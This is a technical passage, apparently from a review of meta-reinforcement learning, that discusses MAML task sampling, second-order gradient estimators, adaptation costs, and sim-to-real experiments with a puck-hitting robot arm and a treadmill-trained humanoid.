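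With friction between 0.05 and 1.0, it is only 5%, so the starting speed has to be close to the roughest table's ideal of 3.1 metres per second. At that speed, a box on the slickest table slides 10 metres. The loss there is so steep that the same step size would take the speed far below zero. Learning a step size for each parameter wouldn't solve this, because the conflict is between environments.

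Collins and colleagues derived a formula for the effect of variety in their linear-regression model. After adaptation, the excess error of ordinary pretraining is roughly

$$1 + \frac{R^2}{r_H}$$

times that of MAML. Here $R$ is the distance between the centre of the easy tasks' solutions and the centre of the hard tasks' solutions, and $r_H$ measures how widely the hard tasks' solutions are scattered. In one of their examples the ratio is about 3. As the hard tasks scatter, it falls towards 1 and MAML's advantage disappears. The formula assumes plenty of adaptation data relative to the number of parameters, so it can't predict the gain for a policy with 10,000 weights and 20 rollouts.

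Mehta and colleagues measured the effect of width on the point-navigation task from the 2017 MAML paper. They kept the original settings and changed only the range of the goal coordinates, with five training runs for each range:

| Range of each goal coordinate | Runs that converged |
|---|---|
| −0.3 to 0.3 | 3 of 5 |
| −0.5 to 0.5 (original) | 5 of 5 |
| −1 to 1 | 2 of 5 |
| −2 to 2 | 1 of 5 |

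Mehta and colleagues tested each policy after one update on goals throughout the widest range. Even the policies trained on that whole range did poorly across it, which is surprising for such a simple task. However, the step sizes and other settings came from work on the original range, and retuning them might have made some of the failed runs succeed. A four-legged robot with a similar navigation task showed no such sensitivity, which they attribute to extra terms in its reward.

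Their results for a simulated humanoid suggest that much of the variation comes from the training runs themselves. Policies trained on headings from 0 to 180 degrees had an average return of 221 at 30 degrees, while those trained on 180 to 360 degrees averaged 81 at 330 degrees. These tests are mirror images, so they should be about equally hard. The spread on the 221 figure was ±92, so comparing two families takes several runs of each. None of these tests varied the dynamics, and the right width for a range of friction values could be quite different.

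ML10 is a more extreme case, because its environments require different skills. The low overall success rates in Atamuradov's test of MAML hide large differences between individual skills:

| Training skill | Success | Held-out skill | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open door | 80% | Close door | 42% |
| Close drawer | 55% | Sweep into a target | 20% |
| Press button | 30% | Open drawer | 4% |
| Sweep | 25% | Place on shelf | 0% |
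| Insert peg | 5% | Pull lever | 0% |
| Basketball | 5% | | |
| Reach | 3% | | |
| Open window | 0% | | |

The low training scores matter more here than the gap between the two groups. A policy that adapts well to its training environments but badly to new ones probably needs a wider family of environments. This policy failed on most of its training skills, including simply reaching for a point, so more variety alone is unlikely to help. Too little training could produce the same pattern, and Atamuradov stopped after 300 rounds, with ten rollouts per task. The paper gives results for only eight of the benchmark's ten training skills and doesn't report repeated runs.

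*Meta-World+* supports the view that training on more skills doesn't help, since MAML's success rate was about the same with 10, 25 or 45 of them. However, *METTA* (Najar, Hasani et al., 2026) reports over 50% success on the held-out skills of ML10 and of its 45-skill version, well ahead of baselines that included MAML. Its policy keeps a memory of earlier rollouts and can distinguish the skills without updating all its weights from a shared starting point. The policy could also see the goal's coordinates, which *Meta-World+* hides in its meta-learning tests, so the two papers' success rates are not directly comparable.

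### With what probabilities

Uniform sampling within the chosen ranges is the default. It is easy to describe, but a policy can do well on average and still fail in some environments. When Mehta and colleagues trained a four-legged robot to run at different speeds, returns rose steadily only for target speeds near zero, where the robot just has to stand still. For faster targets, returns levelled off or fell.

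One response is to sample difficult environments more often. Mehta and colleagues trained a second network to distinguish rollouts made before an update from those made after it. A sampler then proposed more of the environments where the network could identify the adapted policy's rollouts. The method uses rollouts that MAML already collects, so it needs no extra simulation. It made training on the point-navigation task much more stable, including for goals outside the training range. It made no visible difference to the four-legged robot's navigation and little difference to its running. It also did not eliminate *negative adaptation*, in which an update lowers the return.

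Another approach is to predict which environments will be difficult before running them. In predictive task sampling, a small network learns to predict the policy's loss from an environment's parameters. Each round of training has three steps:

1. Draw a large pool of candidate environments.
2. Predict the loss in each one, which takes no rollouts.
3. Train on the candidates with the worst predictions, and use their actual losses to improve the predictor.

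*Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling* (Wen, Tao and colleagues, 2026) identified a weakness in earlier versions of the method. The predictor learned the current policy's losses, but the sampler used its predictions to choose environments for the next policy. A policy update can reverse the environments' order of difficulty, so the sampler may pick ones that have already become easy. In the new version, the predictor takes the latest batch of environments and losses as input and learns to predict the losses after the next update. Its training also reuses the last three batches, with less weight on older ones.

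They compared it with uniform sampling and the earlier predictor over ten runs. The table gives the average return in the worst 10% of environments:

| Test | Uniform | Earlier predictor | New predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, speed | −209.9 | −184.0 | −180.2 |
| Walker, speed | −34.2 | −27.9 | −1.5 |
| Reaching arm, position | −31.1 | −33.2 | −27.8 |
| Lunar lander | 185.5 | 251.8 | 265.8 |
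| Ergo reacher | 70.1 | 75.7 | 78.3 |

The first three tests used meta-learning, and the last two used domain randomisation without adaptation. On the walker, the new method took about 8% longer to run than uniform sampling. Its improvement over the earlier predictor is within the error margins on the cheetah but large on the walker.

Concentrating on the worst environments is risky if some of them are impossible to solve. Rizvi and Tomar's widest ranges included pendulums that the motor could barely control, and this kind of sampler would keep choosing them. Engineers should remove such cases from the ranges first.

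### Using target data to choose the simulations

A few trials on the target can show which simulated environments matter for training. Calibration uses these trials to make the simulator's motion match the real motion. AdaptSim uses them to find simulator settings that produce a good policy, even if the motion matches less well.

Ren and colleagues train an adaptation network entirely in simulation. They pick one simulated environment as the target and choose a random starting distribution of simulator parameters. They train a policy on that distribution and run it in the target environment. The network receives the resulting trajectory and the current average parameters, then raises, lowers or keeps each parameter, in steps of 10–15% of its range. They then train the policy again and repeat. The network's reward is the policy's return in the target environment, so it learns which changes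 to the simulator improve performance on the task. On the real robot, the same loop runs with real trajectories, and the network is no longer trained.

The bottle simulations varied in table friction (from 0.05 to 0.2), contact softness, and the friction and position of a sticky patch. The next table gives scores on simulated targets, where 1 is best. Each pair shows the score for one target inside the parameter ranges, then the average for four targets outside them.

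| Method | Pushing a bottle | Scooping food |
|---|---|---|
| AdaptSim | 0.95 / 0.81 | 1.00 / 0.80 |
| Bayesian calibration | 0.98 / 0.76 | 0.90 / 0.71 |
| Domain randomisation | 0.68 / 0.63 | 0.65 / 0.33 |
| Domain randomisation, then fine-tuning on the target | 0.78 / 0.70 | 0.61 / 0.40 |

Calibration was slightly better for pushing when the target lay inside the ranges, and AdaptSim was better on average outside them. A pendulum test helps explain why, since calibration reproduced the motion more closely than AdaptSim on all four out-of-range targets but led to a worse policy.

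With the real heavy bottle, AdaptSim scored about 0.83 after 16 trials. Fine-tuning the domain-randomised policy took 40 trials to reach a similar score, and its score fell from 0.63 to 0.56 over the first four. AdaptSim had no advantage on real Brussels sprouts, which moved too differently from anything in its training. AdaptSim also needs a simulator and time to retrain the policy between batches of real trials, whereas a MAML policy updates directly from the trials.

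Ma, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *Active Generative Simulation*, address a similar problem for robots that learn by imitation. Their robot arm had ten real demonstrations of each task and could learn from any number of simulated ones. A *rater* network assigns a weight to each simulated example, and a policy trains on the weighted examples for several steps. Ma and colleagues then measure the policy's error on held-out real demonstrations and differentiate through those training steps to improve the rater. The nesting is the same as in MAML, except that the outer step changes the weights on the data instead of the starting parameters. They then average the ratings for each simulator setting and generate new demonstrations mostly around the highest-rated settings.

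The resulting policies succeeded in 58 of 80 trials, with 20 trials on each of four real tasks. Uniformly generated simulations gave 23 successes, real demonstrations alone gave 26, and simulations that an expert had aligned by hand gave 57. Ma and colleagues increased the uniform data from 1,600 to 8,000 demonstrations on two of the tasks, but performance stalled or fell. On the same two tasks, 800 targeted demonstrations gave much better results.

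These real-robot tests varied the task, camera angle, table colour and object positions, so they provide little evidence about friction or contact. The method also can't correct anything outside the parameters it controls, and the background and lighting stayed mismatched. Neither this study nor *AdaptSim* trained a MAML policy on the simulations it chose. It seems reasonable to use a few target trials to centre the family of simulations and MAML to handle the remaining uncertainty, but those trials then count towards the adaptation budget.

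### Which environments to hold back

Engineers should set the test environments aside before tuning anything. Mehta, Handa and colleagues (2020) provide a useful model in *A User's Guide to Calibrating Robotics Simulators*, which benchmarks methods for estimating a simulator's parameters. For each environment, their benchmark holds back one variant inside the training range and one outside it, and it has separate trajectories for training, validation and testing. One of the methods they compared used MAML. It did well with few parameters, such as the mass and friction of a block, but struggled with large sets, which went up to 51 for a humanoid's joints.

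For a policy that has to cross a simulator gap, the held-back environments should include:

- new combinations of parameter values inside the training ranges, to test whether the policy learned the family or only the samples it saw;
- values beyond those ranges, in case the estimates behind them were wrong;
- at least one structural change, such as another contact solver or physics engine, because no test within a single set of equations can reveal how the policy copes with different ones.

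Engineers need a separate validation set because they use results to make decisions. In Atamuradov's test, success on the held-out skills levelled off and then slipped while success on the training skills kept rising. Stopping early might have given a better policy, but if engineers use the held-out skills to decide when to stop, scores on those skills no longer measure performance on unfamiliar environments. Similarly, if an engineer widens the friction range after seeing a policy fail in the second simulator, that simulator has become part of the design process, and the final test needs another one.

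## Estimating the training gradient from a limited number of trials

Once engineers have chosen the environments, they have to estimate MAML's outer gradient from rollouts. This is harder for a policy than for an image classifier, because changing a policy's parameters also changes the data it trains on. If the arm shoves the box at nearly the same speed every time, the rollouts contain little evidence about whether a harder shove would do better, and the inner step is mostly noise. The initial policy therefore has to produce useful rollouts as well as be a good starting point for adaptation, but the original MAML code optimised it only as a starting point.

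### The term that the original code left out

Let $\ell(\tau)$ be the log-probability of all the actions in a rollout, and $g'$ the policy gradient at the adapted parameters $\theta'$. With returns in place of losses, the outer gradient in environment $M$ is

$$\nabla_\theta\, J_M(\theta') = \big(I + \alpha\nabla^2 J_M(\theta)\big)\,g'$$

and the second derivative in it has two parts:

$$\nabla^2 J_M(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[G(\tau)\,\nabla^2\ell(\tau)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[G(\tau)\,\nabla\ell(\tau)\,\nabla\ell(\tau)^\top\big]$$

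The part with the outer product exists because a change in $\theta$ also changes which rollouts occur. Programmers usually average $G(\tau)\,\ell(\tau)$ over the sampled rollouts and let software differentiate the result. Differentiating once gives the correct policy gradient. Differentiating twice goes wrong, because the software treats the rollouts as fixed data and the outer product never appears. Rothfuss, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *ProMP*, showed that the 2017 MAML code had this error, although the theory behind it was sound. The code computed

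$$g' + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[G(\tau)\,\nabla^2\ell(\tau)\big]\,g'$$

and left out

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(G(\tau)\,\nabla\ell(\tau)\cdot g'\big)\,\nabla\ell(\tau)\Big]$$

The omitted term has the form of an ordinary policy gradient for the starting policy, except that the number in round brackets replaces the return. The vector $G(\tau)\,\nabla\ell(\tau)$ is one rollout's contribution to the inner step, and $g'$ is the direction that improves the adapted policy. Their product is large when the rollout moves the inner step in a helpful direction. The term therefore makes such rollouts more likely, and so rewards exploration that makes the next update useful.

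Leaving it out can reverse the sign of the curvature. In environment A from the earlier example, the loss was $\tfrac{1}{2}\theta^2$ and the inner step size was 0.2, so moving the start by 1 moves the end point by 0.8. Suppose the policy draws its action $a$ from a normal distribution with mean $\theta$ and variance 1, and the reward is $-\tfrac{1}{2}a^2$. At $\theta = 2$, the incomplete formula gives a second derivative of +2.5 for the expected return, but the true value is −1. The end point then appears to move by 1.5 instead of 0.8. If the engineer subtracts the average return from every return, a common way to reduce noise, the incomplete second derivative becomes zero and the code computes the first-order MAML gradient.

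The 2017 policies still adapted well, probably because they received reward feedback at every step and didn't have to search for it. Rothfuss and colleagues built a test that did require searching, in which a point had to reach one of four corners but received a reward only when it was close to the correct one. The original MAML code failed to solve this task after three inner steps. With a corrected gradient, the starting policy learned to visit all four corners, and the adapted policy went to the right one.

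### Estimators since 2018

Stadie, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Some Considerations on Learning to Explore via Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, credited the exploratory rollouts directly. Their method, E-MAML, adds the term

$$G(\tau')\sum_{k=1}^{K}\nabla\ell(\tau_k)$$

where $\tau_1, \dots, \tau_K$ are the rollouts behind the inner step and $\tau'$ is a rollout of the adapted policy. This is ordinary reinforcement learning on the starting policy, with the adapted policy's return as the reward. All $K$ rollouts get the same credit, so if one informative shove out of 20 leads to a good update, the other 19 become more likely too.

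Stadie and colleagues tested E-MAML on Krazy World, a grid game in which the effects of tiles and commands change between environments. E-MAML learned faster than MAML and tried more types of tile, but MAML reached a similar final score. The two methods performed about equally well on the simulated robots that Rothfuss and colleagues used. Stadie and colleagues call it an open question whether the added term works by encouraging exploration.

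*DiCE* (Foerster et al., 2018) makes automatic differentiation produce the missing term, which accounts for how the rollouts depend on the parameters. It multiplies each reward by the probability of all the actions so far, divided by the same probability treated as a constant during differentiation. This ratio always equals 1, so the rewards don't change, but its derivatives supply the missing term. The resulting estimate of the second derivative is correct on average, but very noisy.

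Noise is a bigger problem for second derivatives than for gradients, as the one-parameter example shows. At $\theta = 2$, about 22 rollouts bring the standard error of the gradient estimate down to half the gradient's true value. The second derivative needs about 350 rollouts for the same relative precision. With 20 rollouts, the standard error of its estimate is twice the second derivative's true value, so the estimate often has the wrong sign.

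Rothfuss and colleagues accepted some bias to reduce the noise. Their *low-variance curvature* estimator (LVC) uses a separate ratio for each action, whereas DiCE uses a product of ratios over all the earlier actions. LVC accounts for how a parameter change affects the choice of action in each state, but ignores how the change affects which states the policy reaches. Under certain conditions, the resulting bias disappears near a local optimum. In three test environments, the relative standard deviation of the outer gradient was on average 60% higher with DiCE than with LVC, and learning was slower with DiCE.

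ProMP combines LVC with limits on how far one round can change the starting and adapted policies, which allow it to take five outer steps on the same rollouts. It beat MAML and E-MAML on all six main tests, with at least three runs per curve. Two of the tests varied the friction, mass and inertia of a hopping or walking robot, so they are closer to a simulator gap than the 2017 tests, which varied goals and directions. However, the comparison did not include a domain-randomised policy, which Gao and Sener found to be at least as good as MAML on task families of this kind.

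*Taming MAML* (Liu, Socher and Xiong, 2019) instead keeps the full second derivative and reduces its noise with *control variates*, which are quantities that average to zero but cancel some of the random variation. The simplest example is subtracting the average return. In the one-parameter problem, this cuts the variance of the complete second-derivative estimate by 38% and that of the gradient by about half, without changing the average of either.

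These estimators do not determine which inner step the objective should use. In theory, MAML takes an exact gradient step, but a robot can only take a noisy step based on a few rollouts. An outer gradient computed from noisy steps is a biased estimate of the outer gradient for exact steps. *On the Convergence Theory of Debiased Model-Agnostic Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Fallah, Georgiev et al., 2020) removes this bias by changing the objective to the average return after a noisy step. Its method, SG-MRL, was also the first method for this kind of adaptation to have a convergence proof. E-MAML's objective has the same form, and differentiating either one produces the same extra term.

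Rothfuss and colleagues treat the exact-step and noisy-step objectives as the same, but they differ when the return is a curved function of the parameters. In the one-parameter example, an exact step reduces the loss from 2 to 1.28. The average loss after a noisy step is 1.30 with 20 rollouts and about 1.7 with one. The noisy-step objective better describes a robot that can run only a few trials.

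| Estimator | How it treats the changing rollouts | Bias | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original MAML code | Ignores them | Omits a whole term | Lower, as it estimates less |
| E-MAML, SG-MRL | Gives every inner rollout credit for the later return | None for a noisy inner step | High |
| DiCE | Follows the effect of every earlier action | None in the second derivative | High |
| LVC, used in ProMP | Follows each action's effect separately | Some, less near an optimum | Lower than DiCE |
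| Taming MAML | Keeps the full effect and subtracts control variates | None in the second derivative | Lower than without control variates |

ProMP is a reasonable default because its estimator is less noisy than DiCE's and its code needs no separate batch of rollouts for the second derivative. Engineers can check the code for any estimator on a problem small enough to calculate the expected return exactly. They change each starting parameter slightly, recalculate the return after adaptation, and compare its rate of change with the computed gradient. In the one-parameter example, this test would distinguish 0.8 from 1.5.

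### What one outer step costs

The number of rollouts in one outer step is

$$\text{environments} \times \text{rollouts per stage} \times (\text{inner steps} + 1)$$

Each inner step needs a set of rollouts, and testing the adapted policy needs one more. Rothfuss and colleagues used 40 environments, 20 rollouts per environment and one inner step. If they collected 20 rollouts per environment both before and after adaptation, the total was $40 \times 20 \times 2 = 1{,}600$. At 200 time steps per rollout, that is 320,000 simulated steps. Three inner steps would double the total to 3,200 rollouts, while domain randomisation with the same 40 environments and 20 rollouts per environment would need 800. ProMP makes five outer updates with each set of 1,600 rollouts, so it averages 320 rollouts per update.

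Using separate rollouts for the second derivative raises the total number required, but it keeps errors in the second derivative independent of errors in the inner step, which makes the estimator easier to analyse. Beikmohammadi, Khirirat and Magnússon (2026) measured how many rollouts the second derivative needs in *Personalized Federated Reinforcement Learning via Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning*. They trained a small neural network to navigate to a goal, with ten rollouts for the inner step and ten for testing the adapted policy. The median return after adaptation stayed near 0.2 with up to 200 rollouts for the second derivative. It rose to 0.39 with 500 and 1.51 with 1,000, but with 1,000, four of the ten training runs still failed. A reference method that doesn't estimate the second derivative reached 1.73.

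Beikmohammadi and colleagues used six training environments, so 1,000 extra rollouts per environment raise the total for each outer step from 120 rollouts to 6,120. They therefore used first-order MAML for their tests on new goals. They did not try LVC or control variates, so this total may not apply to every estimator of the full gradient.

### How much the start contributes, and how much the update

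Beikmohammadi and colleagues designed their method for *federated* learning, in which agents with separate environments share parameters through a central server but do not share their rollouts. In each round of the experiments, the server sends out the starting policy, every agent takes five outer steps in its own environment, and the server averages the resulting parameters. Each agent later adapts the shared starting policy with a single inner step.

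With enough rounds and rollouts, the full-gradient version provably gets as close as desired to a point where the average outer gradient is zero. Halving the remaining gradient takes about 8 times as many rounds and, with the sharpest bound proved, 32 times as many rollouts per agent. The proof doesn't require the environments to be similar, because bounded rewards and a sufficiently smooth policy limit how far the agents' gradients can differ. However, a point with zero gradient may not be the best starting policy, and for neural networks the smoothness conditions hold only within a limited range of parameters.

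The navigation test had six training goals and three held-out ones. The dynamics were the same for every agent. Each rollout lasted 20 steps, and the agent earned a reward for every step it spent within 0.2 of its goal. On the held-out goals, the average returns over ten training runs were:

| Rollouts used on the new goal | Shared start with one update | Training from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.53 (no update) | 0.27 (random policy) |
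| 100 | 1.52 | 0.25 |
| 200 | 1.94 | not given |

At 100 rollouts, the update added nothing to the return, so the large advantage over training from scratch came entirely from the starting policy. At 200 rollouts, adaptation added 0.41 to the return, while the starting policy was already 1.26 better than a random policy. Beikmohammadi and colleagues also measured the share of rollouts in which the agent entered the goal region at any point. This was 75% for the unadapted policy, 80% after a 100-rollout update, and up to 86% after a well-estimated update, compared with about 90% for policies trained at length on the individual goals.

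A 20-rollout update was too noisy to help, although training had used only ten rollouts per inner step. The training objective was defined for an exact step, so it didn't prepare the policy for a noisy one. Beikmohammadi and colleagues suggest using the debiased objective to fix this. A smaller step size might also help when data is scarce, because halving a small step roughly halves its benefit but cuts the average loss from noise to about a quarter.

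Training the starting policy took 15,000 rollouts per agent, or 90,000 in total. Training from scratch on a new goal took about 2,000 rollouts to match the starting policy before adaptation, so the starting policy saves rollouts overall only after about 45 new goals. The number of training rollouts matters less if training happens in simulation and only the later adaptation uses a real robot.

The held-out goals were also very close to the training goals. All nine lie on a short arc of radius 0.8, with neighbouring training goals about 0.16 apart and each held-out goal midway between two of them. The reward region has a radius of 0.2, so reaching either neighbouring training goal also earns a reward on the held-out goal. The middle of the arc appears to be inside all three held-out regions, so a fixed policy that always went there could do well without adapting. The study does not report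 how a policy trained on the average return performs on the held-out goals, so the high return before adaptation may have little to do with meta-training.

The update contributed much more in their other test, where eight agents had goals at the corners and edge midpoints of a five-by-five grid. These goals require movement in opposite directions, so no fixed policy suits them all. With full MAML, the expected return rose from 0.51 before the update to 0.79 after it. With ordinary training on the average return, it reached 0.68 after the same kind of update, 0.11 less than with full MAML. First-order MAML reached 0.73. However, the researchers calculated these updates exactly, so a robot with limited rollouts would probably gain less.

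A range of friction values is probably more like the arc than the grid. If so, most of the performance on the target may come from the starting policy, and updating it on a small batch of trials may add little or even make it worse. To measure the update's contribution, an engineer can record the return before adaptation and after updates of several sizes, then repeat the test with a domain-randomised starting policy.

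## Adapting a robot arm with policy gradients

Arndt, Hazara and colleagues (2019), in *Meta Reinforcement Learning for Sim-to-real Domain Adaptation*, used policy-gradient MAML to train a policy in the MuJoCo simulator to hit a hockey puck so that it stops at a target. They then adapted the policy on a real KUKA arm holding a floorball stick. As with the box on the table, the puck stops mainly because of friction, which the policy can't observe before it hits.

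The puck slides on a horizontal whiteboard, and a ceiling camera measures where it stops. Targets lie in a 50 by 30 cm area. The team used a blue ice hockey puck with low friction and a red inline hockey puck with higher friction. The red one also resists spinning more, because it touches the board only near its edge.

### The simulated pucks

Each training environment had its own combination of these properties:

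| Property | Range in training |
|---|---|
| Sliding friction along the x axis | 0.15 to 0.95 |
| Sliding friction along the y axis | 0.7 to 1.3 times the x value |
| Torsional friction | 0.001 to 0.05 |
| Rotational friction, for each axis | 0.01 to 0.3 |
| Puck mass | 50 to 500 g |
| Starting position | small random error |

Arndt and colleagues varied the simulated board's friction separately in two directions, although a real whiteboard has no obvious reason to be more slippery in one direction than the other. They did this because the same swing sent the real puck off at a noticeably different angle from the simulated one. They suspected that the blade was bending and that the board was uneven, neither of which the simulator modelled. They hoped that varying a parameter would compensate for these structural errors, and they leave open how well that works in general.

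### An action space made of safe swings

A policy that commands the motors directly explores by adding random variation to each command, which is risky when the robot is holding a stick. Arndt and colleagues restricted the policy to swings that resemble ones they had already judged safe and useful.

They first generated 7,371 swings, each a smooth curve through 17 waypoints, with random strengths and blade angles. They then trained a *variational autoencoder* on these swings. This is a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses each swing into a short code and a decoder rebuilds the swing from it. Training also pushes the codes towards a normal distribution centred on zero, so decoding a random code near zero gives a plausible new swing.

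The code had only two numbers. The team decoded 2,000 random codes, ran the swings in simulation, and found that one number controlled the angle of the hit and the other its strength. They then froze the decoder. The policy receives a target position and outputs a probability distribution over the two numbers, and the decoder turns the chosen pair into a complete swing.

This makes the policy gradient much easier to estimate. Each rollout now contains a single decision, so the return can't be credited to the wrong action within the rollout. The drawback is that the arm can't correct a swing once it has started, and adaptation can't produce a kind of swing that the decoder never learned. The decoder is also reliable only near the codes used in training, a limitation that mattered on the real robot.

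### Sixteen shots per update

Adaptation works in the same way in simulation and on the real arm:

1. Choose a random target and give its position to the policy.
2. Draw a code from the policy's distribution, decode it and make the swing.
3. Measure the distance $d$ in metres between the puck and the target, and compute the reward $-d^2 - \log(d + 0.001)$.
4. After 16 shots, subtract their average reward from each reward and divide by the standard deviation.
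5. Take one policy-gradient step.

Because of the logarithm, small improvements in accuracy still raise the reward noticeably when the arm is close to the target. The reward is about 1.1 at 30 cm from the target, 2.3 at 10 cm and 4.5 at 1 cm.

In training, the policy used 48 simulated shots in each environment to take three inner steps, then 16 more to test the result, for a total of 64 per environment in each outer step. The outer step used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how much one update can change a policy. The outer step also updated the inner step size, which ended near 0.02.

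On the real arm, the team made four updates, one more than in training, using 64 shots per run. They also tested the policy between updates with 16 shots at random targets, using the mean of its distribution so that random exploration didn't affect the score.

### Results in simulation and on the arm

Arndt and colleagues compared the meta-trained policy with one trained using domain randomisation over the same ranges. They tested both in simulation under four friction conditions, with 25 repetitions each. The randomised policy was better before adaptation, as expected from MAML's trade-off, but the meta-trained policy was better after some updates in every condition. In two of the four conditions, updating the randomised policy eventually made it worse, and with medium friction the decline began at the first update.

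Two of the conditions had friction of 0.2 in one direction and 0.8 in the other, a ratio of four. The ratios in training stayed between 0.7 and 1.3, so the meta-trained policy could adapt somewhat beyond its training range, though the equations of motion were the same as in training.

The policies ranked in the same order on the real arm. The meta-trained policy started worse, then improved or levelled off with both pucks. The randomised policy improved with the blue puck over the first updates, then got worse. With the red puck it didn't improve at all, and the team had to stop one run because the policy had moved to codes that the decoder turned into unsuitable swings.

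In *Few-shot model-based adaptation in noisy conditions* (Arndt, Ghadirzadeh and colleagues, 2020), a later paper from the same laboratory, the meta-trained policy missed by an average of 14.4 cm with the red puck and 27.7 cm with the blue one after 16 shots. After 64 shots, the average error, apparently for the blue puck, was 13.8 cm. Repeating the same swing scattered the puck with a standard deviation of roughly 5 to 10 cm.

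If that is the scatter along each axis, even a policy with perfect aim would miss by 6 to 13 cm on average, so an error of 14 cm leaves limited room for improvement. But the target area is so small that a policy that ignored the target and always stopped the puck in the middle of the area would miss by only about 16 cm on average, not counting scatter. The adapted policies did only slightly better than that, so much of what they learned on the real board may have been how hard to hit in general. This fits Arndt and colleagues' explanation for the blue puck's early progress, which is that both policies began by hitting it far too hard and earned much more reward by hitting it more softly.

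### Why updates made the randomised policy worse

To find the cause, Arndt and colleagues looked at which codes the policies chose for 1,000 random targets after each simulated update. All repetitions began with the same policy, but each then learned from its own random shots. The randomised policies drifted further apart with more updates, and some moved away from the region near zero where the decoder is reliable. Outside it, the swings became more erratic, which made the next gradient less reliable and probably pushed the policy even further away.

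The meta-trained policies stayed close together and near zero, even after ten updates. The team hypothesises that training through the updates made those updates stable. The outer step penalises any starting policy from which updating on 16 unlucky shots produces a bad policy. Ordinary domain randomisation never updates on a single environment, so this problem never arises during its training.

Normalising the rewards may have added to the drift. Dividing by the standard deviation gives every batch of rewards the same spread. Early on, most of that spread reflects real differences between good and bad shots. Once the policy hits about as well as it can, more of the spread comes from random scatter in the puck's motion, which normalisation then amplifies. This would explain why the blue puck's results improved at first and then declined. Noise is an even bigger obstacle on a walking robot,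 where policy-gradient MAML failed.

### How much the comparison can bear

The most serious doubt is whether using the same step size for both policies was fair. Arndt and colleagues gave both the value of about 0.02 that MAML had learned, to compare the starting parameters on equal terms. But MAML's training had tuned that value only for its own starting policy, not for the randomised one.

The same step size can have very different effects on two policies. Suppose a policy draws one of the code numbers from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. A shot with normalised reward $\tilde r$ and code $z$ contributes $\tilde r\,(z - \mu)/\sigma^2$ to the gradient for $\mu$. If the rewards are pure luck, the average over 16 shots has a standard deviation of about

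$$\frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{16}} = \frac{1}{4\sigma}$$

so halving $\sigma$ doubles the random kick from each update. A domain-randomised policy has good reason to keep $\sigma$ small, because every random deviation costs it return during training. A MAML policy can afford to explore before its updates. The baseline may therefore have taken much rougher steps at the same nominal size, and a smaller step might have prevented some or all of the deterioration.

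Later work shows how much such choices matter. *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 100 runs fine-tuning ordinary simulation-trained policies on an arm, a four-legged robot and a model race car. The algorithm trains a second network, the *critic*, to predict the return of each action, and adjusts the policy to favor actions with higher predicted returns. Updating the policy as often as the critic, at the same learning rate, did not improve performance on any of the robots. Updating it once per 20 critic updates, at a learning rate of 0.00001, improved performance on all three. The arm had often failed to grasp a cube when first moved from simulation to the real world, but succeeded almost every time after about ten minutes of training, including resets.

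Fine-tuning failed for a different reason in the 2026 results: the critic started with values learned in the simulator, and its errors misled the policy's updates. The puck policy's update has no critic, so the 2026 results don't show that a smaller step would have fixed Arndt and colleagues' baseline. They do show that ordinary fine-tuning can fail at default settings and work well at others. The puck study shows that MAML found initial parameters and a step size that work together, but not how much of the advantage comes from the initial parameters.

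The real robot was tested in too few runs to estimate reliability precisely. Each average rests on 48 shots per puck, but those shots come from only three separately adapted policies. One stopped run out of three is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere between about 1% and 90%. The meta-trained policy finished all six of its runs, which is still compatible with a failure rate of up to 39%. The simulated comparison is better supported, because the team repeated all the experiments three times with similar results, but it uses the same borrowed step size.

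Two pucks also cover little of the family of training tasks. In the 2020 paper, a model trained on the same task placed both real pucks close together, between low and medium friction, and the team concluded that the randomised range had been excessive. A randomised policy trained on a narrower range might have started closer to the target and needed less adaptation. Because domain randomisation was the only baseline, the study doesn't show whether MAML works better than measuring the friction from a few shots and retraining, or than using a policy with a memory of its earlier shots.

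### What the deployment site must supply

In the puck experiment, the reward came from a camera that a robot in ordinary use would lack. Someone also had to put the puck back after each of the 64 adaptation shots and the 80 shots that tested the policy before the first update and after each update. People also had to reset the robots and step in for safety in the experiments by As and colleagues.

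In *Robot Trains Robot* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a robot arm supports and resets a 56 cm tall humanoid as it learns to walk on a treadmill. The arm holds the humanoid by elastic ropes attached to its shoulders. The humanoid can't easily measure its own walking speed, so a controller adjusts the treadmill to keep it upright and in place, and the reward uses the treadmill's speed instead. If the torso tilts too far or the ropes pull too hard sideways, the arm lifts the humanoid and starts a new trial.

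However, safety equipment changes the environment in which the policy learns. With the support arm held high throughout training, rewards rose quickly, then collapsed when Hu and colleagues lowered the arm for testing, because the policy had learned to rely on it. An arm that couldn't follow the robot sideways and forwards dragged the robot back. They got the best results by gradually lowering the arm while letting it follow the robot. An engineer who adapts a policy in a harness should test it with only as much support as it will have in use.

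Their policy also takes a short vector of extra inputs that describes the dynamics, much like the context parameters in CAVIA, and on the real robot they updated only that vector. When they updated the whole policy, training went well at first but soon collapsed. With only the vector updated, the robot's walking speed doubled after 20 minutes of real-world training. In a test at fixed speed, the arm's average vertical force was 0.95 newtons, against 3.65 for the same policy without adaptation. The vector's starting value came from maximising the average return over the simulations, so MAML's outer step did not contribute to these results.

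Restricting the action space, as the puck decoder does, limits which movements the arm can make, at least while the codes stay near zero, but the policy can still choose badly among them. Restricting the set of parameters, as with the humanoid's vector, limits how far the robot's behaviour can change without guaranteeing that any particular movement is safe. For the puck, a simple check could have caught the stopped run earlier by rejecting any code well outside the decoder's training range and restoring the last good parameters if the policy kept producing such codes.

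### Adapting without a reward

Sometimes the deployment site can't supply a reward. In *NoRML*, Yang, Caluwaerts and colleagues (2019) give the example of a walking robot that no longer has access to the tracking system that measured its distance. Their method, no-reward meta-learning, relies on the robot's own movements to reveal changes in dynamics. If an agent commands a step to the right but moves upwards, it can learn something about its actuators without a reward.

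An ordinary inner step often weights each action by its *advantage*, an estimate from the rewards of how much better the action was than the policy's usual behaviour in that state. NoRML replaces this with a weight $w_t$, the output of a small network $A_\psi$ that sees only the state, the action and the next state:

$$\theta' = \theta + \theta_{\text{offset}} + \alpha \sum_t w_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

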